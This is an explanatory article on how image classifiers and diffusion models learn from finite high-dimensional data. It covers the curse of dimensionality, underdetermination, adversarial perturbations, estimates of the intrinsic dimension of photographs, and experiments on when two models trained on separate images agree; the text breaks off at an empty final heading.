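# High-dimensional images, finite training data and the different features that classifiers learn

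## What a classifier has to learn from images of 150,528 numbers

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "leopard" or "cherry". Since the early 2010s, most image classifiers have been neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using a large collection of labelled pictures. That collection is always finite and contains only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, so training constrains how a network treats some pictures but not others. Two networks with the same score on ordinary test photographs may therefore use different features of a picture and respond differently when someone deliberately alters it. Experiments have given partly conflicting answers about how much networks differ in these ways and whether the large number of values in an image is the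 cause.

### One image as one point

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three brightness values, for red, green and blue. In 2012 a University of Toronto team used a neural network to win an annual competition for recognising objects in photographs. The network's five best guesses did not include the correct label in 15.3% of cases, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The team's paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives the input size as 224 by 224 pixels, which many later networks kept. Each image is therefore 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, a count called the *input dimension*, or D. Geometrically, an image is one point in a space with 150,528 axes, and a classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label.

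Image files usually store each value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, so there are 256^150,528, or about 10^362,508, distinct images of this size. The competition's training set comes from a collection named ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that from 2012 to 2014 the training set contained 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 classes, with between 732 and 1,300 in each class. The organisers found the pictures through web search engines and had online workers check the labels. The whole of ImageNet had some 14 million images in 2014, only about eleven times as many as the training set.

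The comparison overstates the difficulty in one respect. Nearly all of the 10^362,508 images would look like television static, and no camera will ever produce them. Learning depends on the *data distribution*, the unknown probability law from which images and their labels come. Most of its probability lies in a very small part of the space, and within that part photographs vary in far fewer than 150,528 independent ways (their intrinsic dimension is low). But nobody can write the law down, so the classifier has to learn from the training sample instead.

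### The curse of dimensionality in two calculations

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase *curse of dimensionality* for difficulties that appear as the number of variables grows. Two calculations, one about distance and one about sample size, show how severe these difficulties can be for images.

Rescaling every value to lie between 0 and 1 makes an image a point in the D-dimensional unit cube. For two points picked uniformly at random from the cube, the coordinates along any one axis are independent, with the same mean and variance 1/12, so the expected squared difference between them is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. Squared differences add up over the D axes, so the expected squared distance between the points is D/6. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, does the same calculation for points from a Gaussian with variance 1 along each axis and gets 2D.

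With D = 150,528, the expected squared distance is 25,088, so the distance is about 158.4. The squared difference along one axis has variance 7/180, so the squared distance has a standard deviation of √(7D/180), or about 76.5. Dividing by twice the distance gives the distance itself a standard deviation of only about 0.24. If one draws 1.28 million random points and measures how far each lies from one more random point, the nearest and farthest will be about five standard deviations from the mean, at roughly 157.2 and 159.6.

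In 50 dimensions, the nearest point is still nearly a third closer than the average one. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports a mean distance of 2.872 for random points in the 50-dimensional cube (√(D/6) gives 2.89) and, with 10,000 points, a median distance of 1.97 to the nearest neighbour. At 150,528 dimensions, the nearest point is less than 1% closer than the average one, even with more than a hundred times as many points. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) proves that, for a fixed number of points, the gap between the largest and the smallest distance, divided by the smallest, tends to zero as the dimension grows.

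Photographs are not uniform random points, so it is unclear how much of this calculation applies to them. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, proved that the distance to the nearest point approaches the distance to the farthest under conditions much broader than independent coordinates, and observed the effect with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. They also identified high-dimensional cases where it does not occur. The calculation is best taken as a warning that the distance between two photographs' raw pixel values may be a poor guide to whether they belong together.

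The other calculation concerns the amount of data needed to estimate the density of the data distribution, the function p(x) that gives the relative likelihood of every possible image x. The only assumption is that p has one bounded derivative, so its value cannot jump between adjacent points. A histogram divides the cube into cells of side h and estimates the density in each cell from the share of the n sample points that fall there. It misses the variation of the true density within a cell, which is proportional to h. There are h^(−D) cells, and the total noise from the counts is of the order of √(h^(−D)/n). The best choice of h makes these two errors equal, which gives h = n^(−1/(D+2)) and an error of the same order.

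No method does better than this in the worst case. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* (Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam, 2024) gives n^(−1/(D+2)) as the optimal rate when error is the absolute difference between the estimated and true densities, integrated over the whole space. Statisticians call this rate *minimax* because it is the best that any method can guarantee for the hardest density. Halving the error requires halving h, which multiplies the number of cells by 2^D, and putting four times as many points in the average cell, which halves the noise. The sample therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(D+2), which is 16 at D = 2, 4,096 at D = 10 and about 10^45,314 at D = 150,528.

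Since this is a worst case, the natural response is to make stronger assumptions. *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (2017) contrasts two rates for the squared error: n^(−4/(4+D)) for a smooth density of unknown shape, and D/n for a density whose formula is known apart from a list of parameters. With D = 150,528 and n equal to the size of the ImageNet training set, and ignoring constants, the first rate is 0.9996, so more than a million images barely reduce the error. The second is 0.12. Nobody has such a formula for photographs, but the comparison shows how much an assumption can reduce the error.

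Vandermeulen and colleagues study an assumption that suits images better, that each pixel depends on the rest of the picture only through the pixels around it. The amount of training data needed then depends on the graph resilience of the grid of neighbouring pixels. This is the smallest number of rounds needed to remove every pixel when each round removes one from every connected piece. Resilience replaces D in the exponent, and for a grid it grows only in proportion to √D. Taking √150,528, about 388, as a rough value, halving the error requires 2^390, or about 10^117, times as many training examples. That is far less than the factor of 10^45,314 without the assumption, but still far more data than anyone could collect.

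The curse of dimensionality can disappear when the data have low intrinsic dimension, as *Minimax Rate of Distribution Estimation on Unknown Submanifold under Adversarial Losses* (2022) shows for smooth densities. It also weakens under a less demanding measure of error, which compares the estimated and true distributions only through the averages of a limited set of functions. *Nonparametric Density Estimation & Convergence Rates for GANs under Besov IPM Losses* (2019) offers this as a possible explanation of why programs that generate images do so well. In practice, however, the analyst does not know in advance what simple structure the data have and has to infer it from the same sample, as the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out.

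### Learning the label without learning the image

The probability of meeting image x together with label y is p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x), where p(x) is how likely the image is and p(y | x) is how likely the label is given the image. A classifier needs only p(y | x) to choose a label, whereas a program that generates photographs must also model p(x) at least roughly.

The Toronto team trained its network only to predict the correct label, adjusting the weights to maximise the average log probability that the network gave to that label across the training images. With 1,000 classes, a label carries about 10 bits of information. Each image takes up 150,528 bytes, or about 1.2 million bits, and the classifier can discard whatever it doesn't need to predict the label.

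This can make the task much smaller. If the label depended only on whether the left half of a picture was brighter than the right half, a learner that knew to compare the halves would need only a handful of examples, whatever the value of D. But the label may not depend on the image so simply. Vandermeulen and colleagues note that the classical rates, which Stone derived in 1980 and 1982, cover regression (estimating a function from noisy examples) as well as density estimation, and the dimension appears in the exponent for regression too. A label that varied across image space in an arbitrary smooth way would be as hopeless to learn as the density itself. Classifiers do succeed on photographs, which is evidence that the label depends on the image in some simpler way, at least over the part of the space that photographs occupy, and that current training methods tend to find this simpler dependence.

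The smaller task also leaves much of a classifier's behavior undetermined. A classifier's expected error is an average over the data distribution, so what it does in a region where that distribution has no probability doesn't affect the average. The training objective covers even less, since it is a sum over 1,281,167 points. Two classifiers that agree on every training image and every likely photograph would earn identical scores, even if one called all static "leopard" and the other changed its answer from one image of static to the next.

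### A linear classifier with free directions

A linear classifier is the simplest one that shows this freedom. It multiplies each value of the image x by a weight, adds up the products to get a score w·x, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the score. If a vector v is orthogonal to every training image, so that v·x = 0 for each of them, then changing the weights from w to w + v leaves the training scores unchanged, because (w + v)·x = w·x + v·x = w·x. The change does affect the score of any image that has some component along v, and the effect is larger when v is longer.

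An example with three values instead of 150,528 can be checked by hand. The training set has one image of each kind, A = (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) and B = (0.1, 0.9, 0.5). The weights (1, −1, 0) give A a score of 0.8 and B a score of −0.8. The vector (1, 1, −2) is orthogonal to both images, so adding five times that vector to the weights produces a second classifier, (6, 4, −10), with the same scores on both. The two classifiers therefore can't be told apart on the training images. But if the third value of A rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the first classifier still returns 0.8 because it ignores that value, while the second returns 5.4 + 0.4 − 6 = −0.2 and switches to the other label.

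Statisticians call it *underdetermination* when many different models fit the same finite sample equally well. An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images, which span at most 1,300 directions, so at least 149,228 of the 150,528 directions are orthogonal to every image in the class. At most 2,600 images constrain a linear classifier for two classes, which leaves at least 147,928 directions free.

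The whole training set has about 8.5 times as many images as there are dimensions. That many photographs can span the entire space, and then no nonzero vector is exactly orthogonal to all of them. A linear classifier's weights can still change with little effect on the training loss along directions in which the training images hardly vary. Suppose the component of the images along a unit vector u has a standard deviation of only 0.001. Adding 10u to the weights then shifts the training scores by a common offset, which a constant term can absorb, with a spread of only about 0.01 around it. Moving an image by 0.1 along u, however, now changes its score by a full unit.

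Low-variance directions arise when neighbouring values in an image are nearly equal. If two such values have equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, their difference has 1/199 of the variance of their sum. Vandermeulen and colleagues plotted these correlations for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images, and found that a pixel correlates strongly with those near it and little with those far away. This is only indirect evidence about 224-by-224-pixel photographs, but sampling the same scene more finely should bring neighbouring values closer together.

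A neural network can fit the same training images in more ways than a linear classifier can. One could add any function that is zero at the 1,281,167 training images to the function the network computes without changing its outputs on those images, and counting directions puts no limit on such functions. The Toronto network had 60 million weights. At 10 bits per label, its training set of roughly 1.2 million images supplied about 12 million bits to set them. The team found that this was not enough to prevent considerable overfitting (a good fit to the training images that fails on new ones) without special measures.

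In the linear case, we can see exactly how training selects one set of weights from the many that fit. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the weights in small steps that lower the training loss. For a linear classifier, every step adds some combination of training images to w. These steps never change the free component of w, which is the part orthogonal to all of those images. If the starting weights are random, the free component keeps its random starting value, so two runs with different starting weights end up with different free components. If training starts from zero, the free component stays at zero. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks any nonzero free component. An architecture and a training method favor some of the fitting models over others. This preference is called their *inductive bias*, and here it alone determines what the classifier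 does along the free directions.

The Toronto team openly relied on such preferences. Their paper argues that object recognition is so complex that "this problem cannot be specified even by a dataset as large as ImageNet", so the model needs prior knowledge to make up for the missing data. Part of that knowledge came from the convolutional architecture. A unit connected to the whole input would need 150,528 weights, while a convolutional filter in the first layer has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363, and the network applies the same filter at every position. This design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that the statistics of an image are much the same everywhere. The team also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph. This multiplied the training set by 2,048, but the copies overlap so heavily that they add far less information than the same number of new photographs would.

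### Features, representations and small perturbations

Underdetermination matters in practice if it affects what a network computes. Here, a *feature* is a function of the input that a classifier computes and uses to predict the label. The linear classifier has only one feature, the weighted sum w·x. The first layer of the Toronto network learned 96 filters, including detectors for edges at particular angles and for blobs of colour. Later layers combine the filters' outputs into more complex features.

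The *internal representation* of an image in a given layer of a network is the list of activations, or outputs of the individual units, that the image produces there. In the last hidden layer of the Toronto network, this list has 4,096 entries. The team took test photographs and found the training images whose lists were closest to theirs. For a photograph of an elephant or a dog, these were other elephants or dogs in a variety of poses, and most were not close to the original in pixel values. Distance between images becomes informative again once the network has transformed them. The demonstration doesn't show whether a second network with equal accuracy would have learned the same transformation.

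A classifier's features may also have to withstand deliberate alterations. An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person sees no relevant difference. The size of the change can be measured with different norms. If δ is the list of changes to the 150,528 values, its L2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its L-infinity norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single value. The two norms can rank alterations very differently. On the scale from 0 to 1, shifting every value by one of its 255 steps has an L-infinity size of 0.004 and an L2 size of about 1.52. Turning a single black pixel white has nearly the same L2 size, 1.73, but an L-infinity size of 1. A claim that a classifier resists perturbations therefore means little without the norm and the size,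 usually written ε.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses a linear classifier to show how high dimension helps an attacker. The attacker changes every value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change then raises the score, and the total increase is ε × m × D, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. If ε is one step in 255 and D is 150,528, the total is about 590m, even though the change to the image is too faint to see. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the changes cancel. For weights of equal magnitude, the typical effect is then smaller by a factor of √D, about 388, which is why a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail under a chosen perturbation of the same size. The argument assumes that m does not shrink as D grows.

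For a neural network, the same paper estimates the worst direction from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then moves each input value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. In the paper's best-known example, a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the perturbed photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

This argument and the one about free directions lead to different expectations about whether separately trained networks share weaknesses. In the three-value example, the weakness came from a component that the data had not fixed. If most adversarial examples arose that way, networks from different training runs should have different weaknesses. But the gradient-sign attack also exploits weights that training does fix, so networks that learned similar weights from similar data should fail on the same inputs.

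To compare classifiers under attack, researchers report *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a stated perturbation size. Trying more attacks can only lower this figure, so a published value is an upper limit. The most common way to raise robust accuracy is *adversarial training*. Each training step perturbs the images to fool the current network, then adjusts the weights to label the perturbed images correctly, often together with the originals. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of the images perturbed by the gradient-sign method. After adversarial training, the error was 17.9%, or an accuracy of 82.1% against that one fast attack. Two control runs trained on images perturbed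 with random noise instead, and the error stayed at 86.2% and 90.4%. Random noise has almost no component along the directions that cause these errors, so training on it barely changes how the network responds to perturbations in those directions.

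## How many dimensions natural photographs occupy

The density calculation gave such enormous sample sizes because it allowed images to vary in all 150,528 directions, far more than real photographs use. Dimming the light or moving a dog one step to the left changes thousands of pixel values, but one or two numbers can describe the change. According to the *manifold hypothesis*, real images lie on or near a manifold, a set that looks like flat d-dimensional space around each of its points, much as the Earth's surface looks flat to someone standing on it. The number d, called the *intrinsic dimension*, can differ between kinds of image. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sketch of handwritten digits in which a 1 varies only in its tilt, while an 8 also varies in its proportions.

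### Counting dimensions from neighbouring images

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated d for seven standard datasets. Their method, which Levina and Bickel published in 2005, relies on how quickly neighbours accumulate around a point. If images cover a d-dimensional set evenly, the number of them within distance r of a given image grows as r^d. When d is large, most of the neighbours inside any ball lie close to its edge, so an image's nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. The method takes the distances T₁ to T_k from an image to its k nearest neighbours and computes

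d ≈ 1 / [average of log(T_k / T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1].

For distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the logarithms of 1.0/0.8 and 1.0/0.9 are 0.223 and 0.105. Their average is 0.164, and the inverse of that average gives an estimate of about 6 dimensions. Distances of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 give about 66. To get one estimate for a dataset, Pope and colleagues averaged these average logarithms over many images, then inverted the result.

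With k between 3 and 20, the estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. Even the highest ImageNet estimate amounts to one dimension for every 3,500 input values.

Nobody knows the true dimension of these datasets, so the team tested the method on artificial images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Their GAN took 128 numbers. When they fixed all but ten at zero, the pictures could vary in at most ten independent ways, and for pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, the estimates settled near 10. The method did much worse at higher dimensions. With 10,000 pictures, the estimates were between 16 and 28 when 32 numbers were left free to vary, and about 20 to 32 when either 64 or 128 were.

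Since the free numbers set only an upper limit, the pictures made from 128 of them might have had fewer dimensions. In another test, the team added noise with 2,560 independent components to CIFAR-10 images. The noisy images had at least 2,560 dimensions, but the estimates were between 136 and 197, so the method clearly underestimated them. Pope and colleagues attributed the shortfall to too few samples. The ImageNet estimate was based on neighbours from a much larger collection, so the highest value it could reach should be greater, but 26 to 43 may still be well below the true value.

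### Does intrinsic or input dimension set the data needed?

The generator also let the team vary the count of free numbers independently of the picture size. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, to tell basenjis from beagles and recorded how the test error fell as the training set grew. With 32 by 32 pixel pictures, the network needed more training pictures to reach a given error as the count of free numbers rose from 16 to 128. The amount of data needed hardly changed when theeam kept 128 free numbers and enlarged the pictures from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels, which raised the input dimension from 768 to 196,608.

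This is direct evidence against the idea that a large number of input values makes images hard to learn from, but it has two limits. First, the resizing only copied or dropped whole pixels. A camera with more pixels also records finer texture, so the two dimensions may rise together in real photographs. Second, the experiment measured only ordinary test error, so it did not test the gradient-sign argument, in which an attacker's advantage depends on the input dimension itself.

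On real datasets, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, the amount of training data needed mostly rose with the estimated intrinsic dimension. There were exceptions when training sets were small, and Pope and colleagues concluded that other properties of the data also matter. *Diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from images and generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps, show a similar pattern. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) compared models trained on images with intrinsic dimension 10 and 100. With 1,000 to 10,000 training images, the generated images were consistently closer to the real distribution at dimension 10.

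### The participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour method

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, used two estimators to measure how many dimensions single classes of natural images occupy. They did this to compare the classes with the far larger regions of input space that networks assign to them.

The *participation ratio* starts from the covariance matrix of the images. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λ_D, are the variances of the images along D perpendicular directions. The ratio is

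d_PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

Four variances of 1 give a ratio of 4² / 4 = 4. Variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 8² / 22, or about 2.9, because one direction has half the total variance. If only one direction has any variance, the ratio is 1.

The participation ratio is easy to compute, but it ignores curvature. Points spread evenly around a circle vary in only one way, yet they have equal variance along two axes, so their ratio is 2. The ratio can also be far too low. Data with variance 100 in one direction and variance 1 in each of a hundred others has 101 dimensions, but its ratio is 200² / 10,100, or about 4. Photographs are somewhat like this, since coarse patterns of light and dark account for most of their variance and fine detail accounts for little.

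The *two-nearest-neighbour method* estimates the dimension d from distances between images. For each image, it measures the distance r₁ to the nearest other image and r₂ to the next nearest, and computes the ratio μ = r₂ / r₁. If the images are evenly spread out to distance r₂, the nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere in a d-dimensional ball of that radius. For any m above 1, the chance that it lies within r₂ / m of the original image is the smaller ball's share of the volume, m^(−d). A fraction m^(−d) of all images should therefore have a ratio above m. Taking logarithms gives −log(fraction above m) = d log m, so the method plots −log(fraction above m) against log m and fits a line through the origin, whose slope is d. The median ratio should be 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 at 2 dimensions, 1.035 at 20 and 1.0014 at 500.

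This method underestimates high dimensions because its assumption that points are evenly spread fails. Suppose 10,000 points fill a d-dimensional unit cube that is divided into 10,000 equal cells. Each cell has a side of 0.01 at d = 2, 0.63 at d = 20 and 0.91 at d = 100. In 100 dimensions, a point's neighbourhood is therefore nearly as wide as the whole dataset. A ball that reaches the nearest neighbours extends past the edge of the data, where there are no points. The number of neighbours then grows more slowly than r^d, which makes the ratios too large and the slope too small. Halving the side of a cell takes 2^d times as many points, so collecting more data helps very little.

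Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this error with 2,000 points from a 128-dimensional surface in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*. The two-nearest-neighbour estimates were off by about 80 dimensions on average, and Levina and Bickel's method did no better. At low dimensions, the error can go the other way. Pope and colleagues found that the two-nearest-neighbour method severely overestimated the dimension of their ten-dimensional basenji pictures.

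Salvatore and colleagues treat their two-nearest-neighbour values for networks' class regions as lower bounds, but consider their samples of natural images large enough for a reliable estimate. They obtained these values:

| Natural images | Input dimension | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 to 24 |
| One class from LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
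| One ImageNet class | 150,528 | about 20 | not measured |

LSUN images have 49 times the input dimension of CIFAR-10 images, but both estimates are only about twice as high. The two datasets also show different subjects, so this comparison is less controlled than the experiment with generated dogs.

### What forty dimensions cost

If photographs vary in d directions, d replaces D in the worst-case calculation for density estimation, and halving the error takes 2^(d+2) times as many examples. At d = 40, a round figure near the top of these estimates, that factor is 2^42, or about 4 × 10^12. Halving the error from ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs would then take about 5.6 × 10^18 photographs.

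This is far smaller than a factor of 10^45,314, but still too large to be feasible. According to the theory that Pope and colleagues cite, the number of examples needed to learn a boundary between two classes also grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. Yet networks learn to classify photographs from about a thousand examples per class. Low intrinsic dimension reduces the amount of data needed, but not by enough to explain this, so inductive bias must account for the rest.

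### Estimates from diffusion models

Diffusion models can estimate dimension without close neighbours. The method adds a little random noise to an image and uses a trained model to remove it. The model can correct noise that pushes the image off the manifold, because the result is unlike a photograph, but it cannot remove noise along the manifold, because the result is another plausible photograph. If the noise has variance t in each input value, each of the d directions along the manifold leaves a squared error of about t, so dividing the total remaining error by t gives an estimate of d.

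Yeats and colleagues report that, with one type of network, this approach estimated the dimension of the 128-dimensional surface with an error of less than 1. But no method was reliable on every shape. On a 32-dimensional torus, the approach was off by 29 with the same type of network, while the two-nearest-neighbour method was off by only 3 to 5.

The new estimates tend to be much higher. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based values of 66 for the digit 1 in MNIST and 152 for the digit 9, compared with 7 to 13 for the whole dataset in Pope and colleagues' work. It describes the older figures as severe underestimates. The absolute numbers for photographs remain uncertain. Kamkari and colleagues found that their estimates changed with the architecture of the diffusion model, but still tended to be higher for images that looked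 more complex or had larger compressed files.

In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) challenge the idea that photographs occupy a single number of dimensions. They trained a network to compute the log probability of an image directly, using ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 grey pixels, or 4,096 values. The network takes a noisy image and the noise level, and training matches the slope of its output with respect to each input to the data. The slope with respect to the image indicates how to remove the noise. Matching the slope with respect to the noise level keeps the probabilities of very different images on one scale. At very high noise, the distribution is almost exactly Gaussian, which fixes the remaining constant in the log probability.

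By one estimate, there are about 10^5,180 ImageNet-like images of this size among 10^9,860 possible images. Across the 50,000 test images, probability density varied by a factor of about 10^14,000. It was highest for small objects on blank backgrounds and lowest for dense textures. Textured photographs still appear in the dataset because there are so many more possible ones, which almost exactly offsets the low probability of each.

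Local dimension varied just as widely. For noise variances from 10^−9 to 10^−2, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, some images had almost no dimensions and others had nearly all 4,096. The most likely images had the fewest. These noise levels include the sizes of change that matter for adversarial examples. Changing every pixel value by 8 out of 255 moves an image as far as adding noise with a variance of about 10^−3. At that scale, a photograph may have few or many neighbours that are also plausible photographs, depending on what it shows.

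Some of the high values may arise because the manifold is slightly thick, which the graininess of a camera sensor could cause. Yeats and colleagues prove that if the data have a spread s in every direction off the manifold and the added noise has standard deviation σ, the denoising error corresponds to at least d + (D − d) × s² / (σ² + s²) dimensions. With d = 40, D = 4,096 and s = 0.01, this lower bound is 80 at σ = 0.1, 2,068 at σ = 0.01 and 4,056 at σ = 0.001. They saw the same trend in generated pictures of cats, which filled most of the 16,384 dimensions of the generator's compressed format at low noise and none at high noise.

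An estimate of intrinsic dimension is therefore hard to interpret without the scale at which it was measured. Differences in scale probably explain part of the gap between estimates of forty dimensions and several thousand, because nearest-neighbour methods measure dimension at the distance between neighbouring photographs, a much coarser scale than faint noise. Estimates at the finest scales deserve little weight. Guth and colleagues note that rounding to 256 brightness levels limits the resolution to variances of about 10^−5, and that their model by construction reaches the full 4,096 dimensions when the noise is small enough.

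Even so, they consider the dimensions they measured too high to explain how networks avoid the curse of dimensionality, and suspect that photographs have some further regularity that nobody has described. Their training runs show how little data a network can need. They split the training images into two non-overlapping sets, trained a separate model on each, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the same images. The probabilities were very different when each model was trained on 100 images, but nearly identical for every image when each was trained on 100,000. The models needed the most data to agree on the most probable images.

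A hundred thousand is far smaller than the worst-case figures, even at forty dimensions. Both models had the same architecture and training method, so their agreement shows that the choice of photographs no longer made much difference. The probabilities could still be wrong, since two models with the same inductive bias can make the same mistake. Guth and colleagues acknowledge this, but take the model's good scores on new photographs as a sign that any shared error is small.

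## Two image models trained on separate sets of faces

Guth and colleagues' two probability models agreed once each had 100,000 training images. In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) had earlier used the same design to test whether a finite sample determines which images a network generates. They trained two diffusion models on separate sets of celebrity photographs, with no picture in common, and gave both models the same random noise to turn into a face. If the sample left the distribution of faces largely undetermined, the two faces should have differed. With 100,000 photographs in each set, they were nearly identical.

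### How a denoiser encodes a density

A diffusion model has no explicit formula for p(x), the density of images. Its main component is a denoiser, a network f that takes a noisy image y = x + z and estimates the clean image x. Each value of the noise z is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Training minimises the squared distance between f(y) and x. Many clean images could have led to the same y, and the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the *posterior mean*, E[x | y], which is the average of those images weighted by their probability given y.

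The posterior mean contains the slope of the density. Let p_σ(y) be the density of noisy images, which is p(x) blurred by the noise:

p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) g_σ(y − x) dx,

where g_σ is the density of the noise. Differentiating g_σ(y − x) with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/σ². Dividing by p_σ(y) then turns the integral into an average over the clean images that could have produced y, so

∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / σ².

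The left side, the *score*, points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. The right side is the ideal denoiser's correction to y, divided by the noise variance. For a one-dimensional check, suppose clean values are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and the noise has variance 1. The ideal denoiser multiplies y by 4/5, so it turns 5 into 4, and the formula gives a score of (4 − 5)/1 = −1. The noisy values have variance 5, so their log density is −y²/10 plus a constant, and its slope at y = 5 is also −1.

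Each step in generating an image follows the estimated score. Two denoisers that compute the same function at every noise level therefore define the same distribution of images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also give a bound on the error in the density:

D_KL(p ‖ p_f) ≤ ∫₀^∞ [MSE(f, σ) − MSE(f*, σ)] σ^(−3) dσ.

Here p_f is the density that f defines, f* is the ideal denoiser and MSE is the mean squared error. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL is the average of log(p/p_f) over real images, and it is zero only if the two densities are the same. So a denoiser that is close enough to ideal at every noise level defines nearly the right density. Because of the factor σ^(−3), the same excess error counts a million times as much at σ = 0.01 as at σ = 1.

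### A perfect fit would copy the training set

The denoiser that best fits a finite training set differs from the ideal denoiser for the true distribution. If the training images were the only possible clean images, the posterior mean would be a weighted average of them, with image x_i weighted in proportion to exp(−‖y − x_i‖² / 2σ²). In high dimensions, one image usually has nearly all the weight.

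Suppose two training faces of 6,400 pixels differ by 0.1 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the squared distance between them is 64. If we add noise with σ = 0.5 to one face, the result is closer to that face than to the other by an average of 64 in squared distance. The log of the ratio of their weights is about 64 / (2 × 0.25) = 128, so the original face has more than 10^55 times the weight of the other, even though the noise in each pixel is five times as large as the difference between the faces. A model with this denoiser ends up at a training image as the noise falls. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) reports that the model would need a training set exponentially large in the dimension to avoid this.

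Diffusion models can therefore produce new images only because training does not fully minimize the training loss. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) shows that, for models trained on CIFAR-10, the losses on training images and on new images fell together at first, then separated as the models began to copy training images. Copying began after a number of training steps roughly proportional to the number of training images.

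Network size also limits copying. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that a small network can represent the true score, but approximating the copying solution takes a network that grows with the sample size. The main network in the face experiment had 7.6 million weights, while 100,000 faces of 80 by 80 pixels contain 640 million pixels.

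### From copying to agreement

Kadkhodaie and colleagues used photographs from CelebA, a database of celebrity faces, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. Their training sets had 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 images, and they removed near-duplicates so that the two sets in a pair would not share a face. The denoiser was a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it. Each network handled all noise levels from σ = 0 to σ = 1.

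With 1 to 100 photographs, each model produced near copies of its own training pictures. With 1,000, the generated faces still resembled a training picture but were distorted in some regions. With 100,000, the two models turned the same noise into nearly the same face, which no longer resembled a picture in either training set. The denoising error was also essentially the same on training and test images. In one example, however, the two models' generation paths separated about halfway and ended at different faces.

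The team saw the same transition with photographs of bedrooms and with a smaller convolutional network of 700,000 weights. For bedroom photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 20,000 training images per model were enough for the models to produce nearly identical outputs.

They also used the gap between training and test error to measure how the amount of data needed changed with image size. Larger images needed more training examples, but the increase from 80 by 80 to 160 by 160 pixels was much smaller than the increase from 40 by 40 to 80 by 80. Both steps quadruple the number of pixels. The team also enlarged the network at each step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of input dimension. Still, the results give no sign that the need for data grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

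In another test, the team shuffled the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same random shuffle for every face. This changes neither the input dimension nor the intrinsic dimension, and an ideal denoiser would do just as well as before, because it could undo the shuffle, remove the noise and shuffle the pixels again. The U-Net did much worse, so its success on ordinary faces depends on an inductive bias that suits images in which neighbouring pixels are related.

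Hunt and colleagues explain how such a bias can prevent copying. In their theoretical model, each output pixel is still a weighted average over the training images, but the weights depend only on a small patch of the noisy image around that pixel. Different parts of the output can then come from different training images and form a new picture. The model copies when a noisy patch carries more bits of information about its source than the base-2 logarithm of the number of training images, which is about 17 for 100,000 images. The number of images needed to avoid copying therefore grows exponentially with the information in a patch, and that information can be far smaller than the number of pixels.

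This theory predicted individual images generated by U-Nets and transformers early in training, with a median r² of roughly 0.85 to 0.93. The match was best after 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined, so the theory does not fully describe what the networks learn later.

### Agreement without a known right answer

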